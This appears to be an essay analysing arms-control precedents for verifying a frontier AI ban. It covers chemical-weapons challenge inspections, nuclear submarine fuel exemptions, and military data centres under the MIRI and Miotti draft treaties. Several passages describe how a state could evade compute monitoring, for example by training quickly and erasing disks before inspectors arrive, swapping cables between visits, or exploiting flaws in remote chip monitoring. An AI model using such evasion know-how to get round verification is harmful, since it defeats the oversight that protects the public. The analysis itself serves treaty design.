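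No president is known to have used the power, and there has been little occasion to, because no state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect. Mathews recalls that in 1992 some people expected at least three or four requests a year. Britain did not make one even after the nerve agent attack in Salisbury. The U.S. government's *Condition 10(C) Report* describes diplomacy as the normal first step when the United States doubts another member's compliance.

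Asada suggests several reasons for this restraint. An inspection that found nothing might clear a guilty state in the eyes of the public, the request might expose intelligence sources, and the accused state might demand an inspection in return. The president's power to refuse inspections makes a return demand more of a problem for the United States, which would have to admit the inspectors or openly break the convention. The power may therefore have weakened the system without being used, by giving the country with the best intelligence another reason not to request inspections. It can't be the whole explanation, since countries without such a law have not requested them either.

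A similar clause in an American law on frontier AI would let the government accept a treaty ban in full and still shield a laboratory from inspection. Other states would at least see the refusal, but they would not know what the laboratory had trained.

### The Moscow theatre and the law-enforcement purpose

In October 2002 about 40 Chechen militants seized a Moscow theatre with more than 800 people inside. On the third day, Russian forces pumped an incapacitating chemical into the building and stormed it. About 130 hostages died, most of them from the chemical's effects and the lack of proper medical care. The authorities had not told the doctors what they were treating. The health minister later said the chemical was based on fentanyl, an opioid.

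Russia could call its use of gas in the 2002 Moscow theatre siege law enforcement, which Article II(9) permits. Many lawyers thought the clause covered only riot-control agents such as tear gas, whose effects soon wear off. But the text permits law enforcement "including" riot control, which suggests it permits something else too, and the convention does not list which chemicals the police may use. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated the right to life by planning the rescue badly, but not by deciding to use the gas. The court was applying human-rights law, so its judgment did not settle what the convention allows.

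The chemical was not on Schedule 1, so the one-tonne limit, the single-facility requirement and the routine inspections did not apply to it. If it had been, Russia could not have cited law enforcement as a justification, because states may not hold Schedule 1 chemicals for that purpose. A government that wanted to develop incapacitating weapons could therefore avoid the strict rules on protective work by describing the project as law enforcement.

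The United States had its own reasons to keep the exceptions broad. Its implementing law counts "imposition of capital punishment" as law enforcement, so that U.S. states can execute prisoners by injection. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate also approved the convention on the condition that the president certify that it did not restrict American use of riot-control agents in certain circumstances.

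The members took 19 years to narrow the law enforcement exception. On 1 December 2021 they decided, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that the aerosol use of chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. Russia and China voted against. The decision interprets the convention without amending it, so a state that opposed the decision can deny that it is bound. The decision also covers only the use of these chemicals, not their development.

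A treaty on frontier AI could easily have the same gap. If it capped protective research but separately permitted "law enforcement" or "public safety", an interior ministry could train a model that the defence ministry was barred from training. Putting all government purposes under a single cap would be safer.

### A declared facility for protective AI research

Suppose a treaty banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the original limit proposed for MAGIC, but let each state exceed it for protective research at one declared facility. The state could use the facility to find out what a dangerous model might do to its networks, for example. If the drafters followed Part VI closely, they might write these rules:

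1. The armed forces, intelligence agencies and police share one site, and any larger run elsewhere in the country is illegal whatever its purpose.
2. The site may use at most 10^25 FLOP a year for training. No single model may exceed that total either, counting the training of any earlier model it was built from. Otherwise a ministry could keep improving the same model in yearly instalments.
3. The site may have only a fixed number of chips, which would serve the same function as the limits on reaction vessels.
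4. The state describes the site 180 days before it opens and declares the size and purpose of every run in advance. Afterwards it reports what the model could do and who has used it.
5. International inspectors count the chips, install instruments that record their use and judge whether each run fits the declared need.

The limit on chips is simple to calculate. Computing capacity is often measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 AI chip. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second and might average 40% of that in a large training run, or 4 × 10^14. Over a year, which is about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, that adds up to roughly 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP per chip. A site with 800 H100-equivalents would need the whole year to reach 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors could verify the limit mostly by counting chips, without reading any secret code.

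This would be a real concession for a defence ministry, because commercial models already exceed the ceiling. The ministry would also have to let foreigners into a secret laboratory. Chemical defence laboratories have put up with this for almost thirty years, which is the best reason to think it is possible.

### One copy of a model

The chemical limits work because protective work needs much smaller quantities than war does. The United States once had 31,500 tonnes of chemical weapons, according to the Arms Control Association, so the one tonne it may now keep is about 0.003% of its old arsenal. The further protective facility, which may make 10 kilograms a year, would need a century to produce one tonne. A government that expelled the inspectors would still have to build factories to produce a militarily useful stock, which would give other states some time to react.

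A ceiling on training provides no such margin, because one copy of a dangerous model is enough. Testing uses up a chemical sample, and the annual declarations record how much is left, but a model can be tested any number of times and still be intact. A government that wanted a breakout, meaning a dash to build the forbidden thing before others could stop it, could move the file to ordinary data centres and use the model there, since the 800 chips would limit only what it could train.

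The treaty would therefore need a rule against any model leaving the facility, which Part VI lacks. Inspectors would have to watch every connection and storage device, and the ministry would have to bring copies of its networks to the model for testing. Even then, a single theft could defeat the arrangement, whereas stealing a few grams of nerve agent, though dangerous, would not give anyone an arsenal.

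Challenge inspections would also be less effective for AI than for chemicals. Asada cites experts who think that a five-day delay matters little because traces of a chemical agent remain in the equipment even after thorough cleaning. A model leaves no such residue. With 100,000 H100-equivalents, a state could finish a 10^25 FLOP run in about three days, copy the model elsewhere and erase the disks before the inspectors got in. The inspectors would still find the data centre, which is too large to hide in five days, but it might have a lawful commercial use. Only instruments installed before the run could reliably show what the chips had done, so monitoring would have to cover all large data centres, not just the one declared for protective work.

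The ceiling on training would be difficult to set, and unlike the convention's one-tonne limit, it would have to fall as algorithms improved. The chemical negotiators also knew roughly how much agent an army needs from decades of military experience. Nobody knows how much training produces a model that its makers cannot control, and a protective facility could find out by training one. If states want the facility mainly to study misuse, they can set the ceiling near the level of models already in wide use and accept the remaining risk. If they fear losing control, they would have to set it well below any level at which they doubt a model could be controlled, and the defence ministry might then decide the facility was not worth having.

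## Nuclear safeguards, submarine fuel and the American national-security exclusion

More than 180 countries let international inspectors count their nuclear material, but their agreements allow them to exclude material used in naval reactors. The United States, which may legally have nuclear weapons, has a different agreement that lets it keep inspectors away from anything of direct national-security significance.

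These agreements implement the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which lets the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France keep nuclear weapons. Every other member promises not to acquire them and accepts safeguards, the accounting and inspections that verify that no nuclear material is used for weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections, but countries keep their own nuclear material. In 1946 the United States had proposed that an international body own it instead.

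### How inspectors account for uranium

The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, usually called INFCIRC/153, aims at the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". The state keeps accounts for each plant, and inspectors check them against their own measurements. For any period, the material unaccounted for is the opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments and the closing stock. If a plant starts the year with 400 kg of uranium, receives 100 kg, ships 150 kg and ends with 348 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. The inspectors must then judge whether measurement error could explain the gap. Seals and cameras monitor the material between visits.

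Uranium-235 is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The IAEA defines a significant quantity as roughly enough material for one bomb, which is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235). For less enriched uranium the figure is 75 kg, because a bomb-maker would have to enrich it further. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of fresh bomb-usable material within about a month, and of material in used reactor fuel within about three.

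### Taking fuel out of the count

The NPT requires safeguards only on material in "peaceful nuclear activities", and it forbids only nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosives. A submarine's reactor is military but isn't an explosive, so the treaty neither forbids it nor requires safeguards on its fuel. In *Six Questions on Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards*, Mayhew (2023) explains that this holds at any level of enrichment, whether the state makes the fuel or imports it.

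Paragraph 14 of the standard agreement sets out what a state must do if it wants to use safeguarded material this way:

1. The state tells the IAEA about the activity. It must make clear that the use breaks no earlier promise to keep this material for peaceful purposes, and that it will not make explosives from the material while safeguards are off.
2. The state and the IAEA agree on an arrangement that identifies, "to the extent possible", the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.
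3. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material, and of any exports.
4. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to a peaceful activity.

Each arrangement requires the IAEA's agreement, which the agency must give "as promptly as possible". That agreement covers only timing, procedures and reporting, and must not involve approving the military activity or learning classified information about it.

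The drafters deliberately limited the IAEA's role. The director general's first draft required approval from the Board of Governors, which now has 35 member states. According to Mayhew, members of the negotiating committee objected that no state should be able to block an arrangement because it disliked a use the treaty allowed. The committee dropped the requirement. A state therefore more or less grants its own exemption, though it has to announce the exemption and report how much material is involved.

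Safeguards stop "only while the nuclear material is in such an activity". This plainly covers fuel in a submarine's reactor, but it is less clear whether it covers uranium that a plant is still enriching for the navy, or fuel in a naval store. On a broad reading, a state could make much of its fuel industry exempt from safeguards by saying that it served submarines.

### How many bombs are in a submarine

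American and British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium, and neither government publishes how much a reactor core contains. Outside estimates range from roughly 200 to 500 kg. If 93% of that is uranium-235, a core contains about 186 to 465 kg of it, or 7 to 19 significant quantities. A fleet of eight, the number Australia plans to have, would hold about 60 to 150 significant quantities.

Under another paragraph of INFCIRC/153, a state can ask the IAEA to exempt small amounts of plutonium and enriched uranium from safeguards, up to a total of 1 kg. Paragraph 14 sets no limit on quantity or time. The newest American cores should last as long as the submarine, about 33 years, so safeguards designed to detect a loss within months could be suspended for decades.

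A government would find it hard to divert the fuel to a bomb, however, because it would have to bring the submarine into a dockyard, cut open the hull, remove an intensely radioactive core and separate the uranium chemically. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether the country has a plant that could process the fuel. Other countries would also probably notice that the submarine was out of service.

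### Australia's sealed reactors

No state has completed an arrangement under paragraph 14. Canada planned in the 1980s to buy nuclear-powered submarines but gave up the idea in 1989. Australia became the first real test in September 2021, when it announced the AUKUS partnership with Britain and the United States.

Australia has promised not to enrich uranium, make reactor fuel or reprocess used fuel. Its partners would supply the reactors as complete, welded units. In a June 2026 update to the Board, *Agenda item 11* (Australian Embassy in Vienna, 2026), the three governments promised that the IAEA would be able to confirm that Australia had not diverted declared material, misused declared facilities or hidden any other nuclear work. According to the embassy, the agreement between the three governments, in force since January 2025, bars the transfer of nuclear material to Australia until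 Australia has an arrangement with the IAEA.

The details are still under negotiation. According to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), the subjects include advance notice of transfers, checks before the fuel enters the arrangement, the arrangement's duration and when safeguards resume. Australia has given the IAEA early designs for its planned facilities. Inspectors examined the site of the future shipyard in May 2023 and visited a naval base. They have since collected environmental samples, which can contain traces of undeclared nuclear work, and they study satellite images.

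Australia should be able to keep most of its promise, because it has very little nuclear industry in which to hide anything and already gives the IAEA wider access than the standard agreement requires. It is harder to show that nobody has diverted the submarine fuel, because nuclear submarines stay at sea for long periods and inspectors cannot follow them (WorldECR, 2022). Inspectors might check the welds whenever a submarine returns to port, but paragraph 14 doesn't oblige Australia to let them near the reactor, and the three governments have not publicly explained how such checks would work.

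China has repeatedly put AUKUS on the IAEA Board's agenda because it objects to the transfer of weapons-grade uranium to a country without nuclear weapons and wants governments to discuss it collectively. Mayhew writes in *Naval nuclear propulsion and IAEA safeguards* that opponents of AUKUS have mainly asked for a special committee of the Board to negotiate a model arrangement for all such countries. Russia's ambassador-at-large, Andrei Belousov, told the IAEA's General Conference in September 2026 that the Australian fleet was a serious challenge to the existing system of nuclear control, according to Life.ru's *МИД РФ назвал AUKUS вызовом для системы ядерного нераспространения* (2026).

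Britain's foreign ministry replied to China on behalf of the three AUKUS partners on 10 September 2026 (*UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026*, FCDO, 2026). It argued that the NPT permits transfers at any level of enrichment, that the treaty's drafters foresaw naval reactors, and that the IAEA's statute lets the agency negotiate with a member in confidence. It also called the suggestion that Australia would bypass the Board "categorically false", because the Board would receive the finished arrangement for "appropriate action".

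The partners are right about the treaty's text. China has a better case on precedent, even if its motives are mostly strategic. Most governments trust Australia, which has no enrichment plants, but an arrangement that suits Australia could become the starting point for a country that has such plants and is not trusted. The phrase "appropriate action" also leaves open whether the Board could reject the arrangement. Paragraph 14's drafters did not want the Board to have that power, but a director general who ignored a hostile majority on the Board would be in a very awkward position. The Board has not had to face this question yet, because Australia and the IAEA were still negotiating five years after the AUKUS announcement.

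### Brazil and South Korea

Brazil has worked on a nuclear submarine since the late 1970s and is designing the boat, the reactor and the fuel itself. In December 2021 it told the IAEA that it wanted to negotiate "special procedures" for the fuel (IAEA, 2024). The legal basis is Article 13 of an agreement that Brazil and Argentina share with the IAEA and their own joint inspection agency. A Brazilian working paper published by the UN stresses that Article 13 is worded to provide special procedures for applying safeguards while the fuel is in the submarine, whereas under paragraph 14 the ordinary safeguards stop. The difference may be small in practice, since inspectors would have no more access to a Brazilian submarine at sea than to an Australian one.

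Brazil told the NPT's review conference in 2026 that its submarine would use low-enriched uranium and posed no proliferation risk. Low-enriched fuel is safer, but Brazil has its own enrichment plants, so it could in principle raise the fuel to weapons grade. Australia would have weapons-grade fuel but no means of processing it, and it is not obvious which case should worry an inspector more.

Brazil has also long refused to sign an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and wider access to look for undeclared nuclear work. The Rio Times, citing the newspaper Folha, reported that diplomats in Vienna thought it would be difficult to approve the special procedures without such a protocol or something similar. Talks on the procedures have continued since 2022 without an agreement. The navy may not need an agreement soon, because the submarine programme is short of money and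 needed an extra 1 billion reais (nearly $200 million) in 2026 to avoid disruption, according to Army Recognition's *Brazil wants 3 nuclear submarines to cut response time*.

South Korea also gave formal notice in 2026 that it wanted to negotiate under its own version of paragraph 14, as The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026) reported in September. It plans to launch its first nuclear-powered submarine in the mid-2030s, using uranium enriched to below 20%. In its first report on the project, on 19 November, the IAEA said it was satisfied with the country's cooperation, according to The Korea Herald's *IAEA issues first report on S. Korea's nuclear-powered sub project* (2026). IAEA director general Rafael Grossi had already said that with "a very solid agreement" there "shouldn't be any proliferation concerns" (Prokerala's *South Korea's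 nuclear-powered submarine program poses no proliferation concerns* (2026)).

South Korea exempted its military from its AI law with one article and a decree. To exempt submarine fuel from nuclear safeguards, it has to notify an international body, negotiate and report quantities, which is a much heavier burden. Even so, governments are seeking this exemption. The safeguards clause that allows it went unused for half a century, and now three countries want to use it within five years of each other.

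The Federation of American Scientists' *Prospects for Safeguarding Brazil's Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2017) predicted that how strongly nuclear-weapon states opposed a new nuclear submarine would depend on which country was building it. In 2021, the United States and Britain offered the technology to their ally Australia, and their main rivals, China and Russia, objected.

### The inspections America can switch off

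The NPT does not require the United States to accept any inspections. President Lyndon Johnson offered in 1967 to accept them anyway, except for activities with direct national-security significance. West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries had complained that safeguards would cost their nuclear companies money and might expose trade secrets, while American competitors would be exempt. Johnson's offer became a safeguards agreement, which took effect in 1980.

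The United States later also accepted an Additional Protocol. The IAEA drew up the model for these protocols after inspectors discovered in 1991 that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. According to *Additional Protocol*, a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the American version, in force since 2009, is nearly identical to the model except for an article that exempts sites and locations associated with activities of direct national-security significance.

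American officials alone decide what falls under the exclusion. For a military contractor, the process can begin with the manager of its defence programme, whom the Pentagon's purchasing rules (the DFARS) require it to notify when it has to report an activity under the protocol. The manager then either assesses whether and how inspectors could have access, or sends a written justification for excluding them to the treaty office of that part of the department. Every agency with a security interest also examines each site before the government declares it to the IAEA. Under the U.S. Code, the president must send Congress any planned changes to the list of sites at least 60 days in advance.

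The IAEA has no part in this process, cannot appeal the result, and does not receive a list of what the United States has left out. Congress reinforced the exclusion when it put the protocol into American law in 2006. The U.S. Code's *Protection of National Security Information and Activities* forbids officials from giving inspectors classified information, or information of direct national-security significance about sites linked to the Defense or Energy Departments.

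Managed access is for sites that the government declares but that have something secret in or near them, and it works much as it does under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In other countries, it must still let the IAEA do enough to establish that there is no undeclared nuclear work. NTI's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021) notes that the United States has kept the right to decide when and where to use it. The officials who want to protect a secret therefore also decide how much the inspectors may see.

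Congress added its own precautions. The U.S. Code's *IAEA inspections and visits* requires American officials to accompany inspectors at all times, and the president to assess at least every five years whether secrets are leaking. A dust sample can contain traces of work in a building the inspectors never entered, so the Code also bars wide-area environmental sampling if it would give the IAEA access to anything of direct national-security significance.

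In *22 USC 8101*, Congress describes the protocol as "completely voluntary" and says the United States joined to demonstrate its commitment to non-proliferation and to open its civil nuclear industry to the same inspections as other countries'. American diplomats could then ask other governments to sign protocols without seeming to demand something the United States had refused. The Pentagon's power to keep inspectors out does little to undermine that purpose.

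The national-security exclusion also does little harm because the activity it covers is legal. Even a secret American bomb factory would not breach the NPT. Under a frontier AI ban that bound every state, however, an excluded building might contain what the ban prohibited. American negotiators would still have reason to ask for the same exclusion, because the IAEA has already accepted its wording twice.

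### What an inspector could confirm at a classified data centre

Under paragraph 14, a state can withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a stated use, and inspectors still know how much was withdrawn. The American exclusion keeps entire sites out of inspection, and the United States alone decides which ones. A classified data centre today is much more like an excluded American site, because no government tells an international body how many chips it holds or what they are used for.

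A treaty could bring the rules for such a site closer to the submarine arrangement. The government would declare the number of chips and promise to use them only for running finished models, which a ban on frontier training would presumably allow. Inspectors could count the chips before installation and after removal, and check that the site's power supply was consistent with the declared number.

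That would give inspectors an upper limit on the computation the site could have done. But each H100-equivalent performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP a year. To guarantee by counting chips alone that the site stayed below the original MAGIC limit of 10^24 FLOP for a year, inspectors would have to hold it to about 80 chips, which is far too few for most military purposes.

Inspectors could not confirm that a military's chips had been used only to run models, not to train them. Switching from running models to training them mostly takes different software, and every chip is still there afterwards, so the inspectors' count would be correct even if the government had broken its promise. By contrast, a navy would need a dockyard and a chemical plant to take uranium out of a sealed reactor, and the accounts would show a shortage when the core came back.

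If the government used an American-style exclusion instead, inspectors would not even have the count. They could estimate the site's capacity from satellite images of its buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, but only if they knew where the site was.

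## Draft treaties against superintelligence and the problem of military data centres

In November 2025, four researchers at MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains the full text of a draft agreement to halt frontier AI development worldwide and a commentary on each article. The agreement would forbid governments from training frontier models themselves, and it has no clause exempting defence. But it allows lighter inspection of sensitive sites, and the United States and China could each block a challenge inspection of their own bases.

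Unlike MAGIC, the agreement has no permitted developer. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades. One condition for ending it could be a globally monitored development project, which might then have a monopoly on development.

### A ban on the state's own training

Under Article I, each party promises not to "develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" superintelligence, and to prevent anyone else within its jurisdiction from doing so. The draft defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Article IV imposes the same two duties for large training runs, and Article VIII does so for prohibited research. A state whose laws completely stopped companies from training frontier models would still be in breach if it trained one in an army laboratory.

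The draft sets low limits on training compute. It bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need permission. Within 120 days, every group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity (about $500,000 worth in 2025) must be in a facility that the state has declared and opened to monitoring. None of these rules exempts government-owned chips.

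An army also could not argue that its purpose was protective, as the CIA did with its replica germ bomb, because Article II presumes that anyone who trains AI above the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

The rule on medium-sized training runs might shock a defence ministry more than the ban. Before a run above 10^22 FLOP can start, an American and a Chinese inspector must both be at the site and approve it in writing. The state must also give the agreement's technical body all the code and supervised access to the data. Sixteen H100s can do that much training in about a week, so a Pentagon contractor training a fairly large model to recognise vehicles in drone footage could need a Chinese inspector's written approval. Scher and colleagues expect some training data to be classified and would bar inspectors from taking any of it away.

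The Pentagon would probably seek an exemption under the fourth paragraph of Article IV, which lets the technical body authorise exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for safety evaluations, medical technology, self-driving vehicles and anything else that its director-general considers safe. The United States and China could each veto an exception, but they could also agree not to veto each other's military exceptions. Such a deal would make more sense if they mainly feared third countries than if they feared superintelligence.

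Article VIII covers research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on more efficient AI chips. States may not conduct, fund or procure research that the technical body classes as prohibited, so the article would affect even military research agencies that never train a large model. Research on specific applications stays legal. The examples are all civilian, such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation, but an army could presumably keep developing narrow software for logistics or targeting.

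### Less access where the secrets are

Militaries could regain special treatment under Article VII, which covers how declared chips are used. It requires continuous on-site verification, which may include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and devices that can switch chips off remotely. Paragraph 5 allows the methods to vary with a site's "sensitivity as relevant to national security". Sensitive sites might have more automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less physical access.

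Scher and colleagues argue that lighter monitoring methods would make the agreement easier for militaries and intelligence agencies to accept, since they "may not want any monitoring" of their data centres, many of which have nothing to do with AI. Somebody would still have to verify that no dangerous work was happening at these sites. Scher and colleagues concede that unequal treatment could weaken the agreement if other states thought it unfair.

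A more practical difficulty is that the automated methods aren't ready. Scher and colleagues think that current remote monitoring probably has security flaws that a chip's owner could exploit. They cite an estimate that chip mechanisms able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Until then, they write, inspectors must be on site continuously or the chips must be switched off. Paragraph 5 would rely most heavily on immature technology at the sites whose owners employ professional hackers.

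The third paragraph of Article VII requires owners to switch off any chips that the technical body decides it cannot verify. But the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions, so either could block a shutdown of its own data centres.

The most promising compromise is to limit the speed of the cables. With 2025 algorithms, chips that train a large model together have to exchange far more data than chips that run one. Inspectors could check that a site had only slow connections, and seal them, without reading any files. This form of managed access would let an army run existing models on its secret data. It would fail if the army replaced the cables between visits or found a way to train over slow connections. The draft restricts research on such methods, but a secret programme would have a strong incentive to pursue it.

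### An inspection that needs the suspect's vote

Any party may ask for a challenge inspection under Article X, but the agreement's Executive Council must approve it by consensus. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and MIRI writes that it may never have more. If Japan suspected a violation at a Chinese base, China could block the inspection, but Japan could not block an inspection of its own bases.

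Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its voting rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it. In their draft, one vote out of two can stop an inspection. Once an inspection is approved, the state must let the team in within 24 hours, compared with about five days under the Convention, and officials may search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime.

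Another version of the treaty avoids the veto. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, written to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a 15-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and the other parties elect the remaining ten. A simple majority can approve a challenge inspection, so if all 15 members voted, the United States would need seven others to vote with it to block an inspection of an American base.

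Scher and colleagues defend the smaller council because it can act quickly and because no agreement could work without both powers. That seems right, but it doesn't mean each power needs a veto over every inspection. Both powers accepted the chemical convention's rule, although Congress then gave the president the power to refuse inspections. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles gave the United States and the Soviet Union a yearly quota of short-notice inspections at each other's listed sites, without a vote. The MIRI draft already caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one country. The draft could let each council member order perhaps five of those a year on its own authority.

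As the text stands, vetoing an inspection could lead to a military attack. Suppose China has good evidence of a secret American training site and the United States blocks the visit. China can demand an explanation within five days, but the council cannot find a violation without the American vote. Article XII then lets a party with credible evidence act alone, first with measures such as sanctions and, as a last resort, by sabotaging or bombing the data centre. Other parties promise not to treat a measured attack as aggression. The council reviews the attack afterwards, but China can veto its decision. The United States seems very unlikely to accept such an attack without responding, even though it had signed the treaty.

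The veto may be less harmful in practice, because a government that refused an inspection would look guilty and could expect its rival to refuse the next one. That would deter refusals if each side feared the other's programme more than it valued its own.

Scher and colleagues accept that intelligence services may not be able to see inside a rival's military facilities, so they rely partly on whistleblowers. Article X protects public officials and contractors who report violations, forbids their governments to prosecute them and has other parties offer them asylum. These protections are far stronger than those in the British superintelligence bill. Article X is also among the provisions that intelligence agencies would fight hardest, because the United States would have to let an NSA employee report a classified data centre to an organisation that passes all its information to China.

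### Penalties and the people who do the work

Article IX leaves punishment to each state. A domestic agency must penalise "domestic researchers and organizations" that do restricted research, and the state must pass whatever laws the agency needs. An army laboratory might count as an organisation, but the article doesn't say so, and the agency would have to punish its own government's employees for work the government had ordered. If the agency declined, no international prosecutor would take the case.

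In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest a stronger alternative, extending the idea of crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. This would matter a good deal for military scientists, because under the statute of the International Criminal Court, nobody accused of a crime against humanity can plead that they were following orders. The United States and China have not joined the court, however, so they would have to accept the rule separately.

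The same article also proposes tracking researchers, which is a better way to find secret programmes. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, and think that a few hundred of them are critical. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, perhaps with someone from the home government in the room, and monitor where they worked. An army could coach its scientists before an interview, but it could not easily hide that many of the best-known people in the field no longer had visible jobs. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb because their nuclear physicists had stopped publishing.

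### How long a military data centre would need

The danger from a single unmonitored site depends on how fast it could train a forbidden model. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 can do about 9.9 × 10^14 useful operations a second. This is faster than the 4 × 10^14 of a more typical large run, because they assume less precise arithmetic and better use of the chips. The training time is the total FLOP divided by the number of chips and by this speed. For 16 chips and 10^24 FLOP:

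10^24 ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about two years.

The same calculation gives the other times below. The last column is their judgement of how easily other states could find a site of that size.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Difficult |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 117 days | Probably easy |
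| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. Going by the right-hand time column, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could do the computing for any one of those models in under four months. It would also need Anthropic's methods and data, or people who knew how to reproduce them.

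backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the disclosure bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring computing power, because unmonitored chips may soon be enough for a dangerous model. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP. For civilian chips, the MIRI draft seems to have an adequate answer to the worry, since the largest group it leaves unmonitored would need two centuries to reach 10^26 FLOP. It has no such answer for a military site that escapes full monitoring.

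Ten thousand H100-equivalents is no longer a large number. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so a site of this size would need 0.5% of one supplier's output for that quarter. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. An army could fill the site with 1% to 10% of those smuggled chips, which would not appear in official sales records.

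Sites at known locations are the harder cases. The NSA has a data centre in Utah, built to store and process intelligence, with a power supply of about 65 megawatts. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, or perhaps 1,400 with its share of the servers and cooling, so the site could power about 46,000 of them. Together they would reach 10^26 FLOP in under four weeks. There is no public evidence that the NSA has filled the site with AI chips, but satellite images and electricity records could not rule it out. Chinese inspectors would have to go inside to check, but Article VII offers more limited access to this sort of building.

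How often inspectors would have to visit depends on the limit they were enforcing. At a site with 10,000 chips, monthly visits would probably catch a run of 10^26 FLOP about a quarter of the way through. By then the site could have done 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, 26 times the draft's limit of 10^24. To stop the run at that limit, inspectors would have to check every day. Periodic tours with the sensitive rooms closed would not be enough, so in practice inspectors would have to be stationed at the site or leave instruments running there.

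Secret research would make these figures worse. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If a military laboratory kept up that pace for two years while everyone else obeyed the research ban, it could match a 10^26 FLOP model with about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. This would take 13 days at a site with 10,000 chips, and a little over four months at one with 1,000 chips, which other states might never find. The ban on research is therefore at least as important for armies as the ban on large training runs. It is also much harder to verify, because a small team can do a lot of the research on a modest number of chips.

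### What the 2023 treaty asks of armies

Miotti's 2023 draft, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, bans "civilian or military" systems above 10^24 FLOP. It also bans human-level AI and superintelligence for civilian or military purposes, no matter how little computing they took.

In one way it binds states less clearly than the MIRI draft. Each state "undertakes to prohibit" military development, whereas in the MIRI draft each state promises not to conduct it. A lawyer could argue that a government had complied by passing a prohibition, even if its army then ignored it. The argument is weak, because a government that orders a training run is plainly not prohibiting it, but a few more words in the treaty would have ruled the argument out.

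Miotti's treaty is stricter on militaries because it covers possession and use as well as development. The Pentagon would have to give up most of the advanced models it now uses, whereas Scher and colleagues would let it keep running them. That concession seems sensible, because generals would have less reason to fight a ban on future models if they could keep their current ones.

The 2023 draft has much weaker verification. States report their own large concentrations of chips, and the parties still have to negotiate the agency that would verify those reports. Parties must report anyone they suspect of dangerous development to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China could veto any action against themselves.

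A state could also leave Miotti's treaty with all its chips after six months' notice, and its army could start a large training run the next day. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice, and the departing state must disable its large groups of chips or hand them over before it leaves. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice. North Korea left the NPT and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. It would be at least as hard to make a nuclear-armed state keep a promise to surrender its military's computers.

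### State programmes in *A Narrow Path*

ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, has three phases. The first is meant to prevent "anyone" from developing superintelligence for 20 years. The second would set up international institutions that can withstand geopolitical rivalry and "rogue development by state and non-state actors". ControlAI therefore treats state programmes as a danger, though "rogue" fits a government outside the system better than a member's authorised defence laboratory.

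The first phase depends mostly on national regulators. They would license large training runs, and could stop a project, revoke a licence, prosecute individuals or break up a company and auction its assets. These powers are strong against a business, but an army has no shareholders who could lose money, and a ministry ordered by its government to train a model would be unlikely to apply for a licence. The plan leaves most of its measures against state defection until the second phase, by which time a government could have spent years building its own programme.

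### Chinese regulators and the People's Liberation Army

*A Narrow Path* also expects national regulators to be adequately independent of political decisions. One objection is that a Chinese regulator could not be, because China's regulators work inside a system that the Communist Party runs and tend to enforce rules in campaigns that follow the Party's priorities. In 2020 they halted the stock-market launch of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start, reportedly because the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, had personally decided to stop it. Local officials who want growth and prestige may also protect an AI company from inspectors sent by Beijing.

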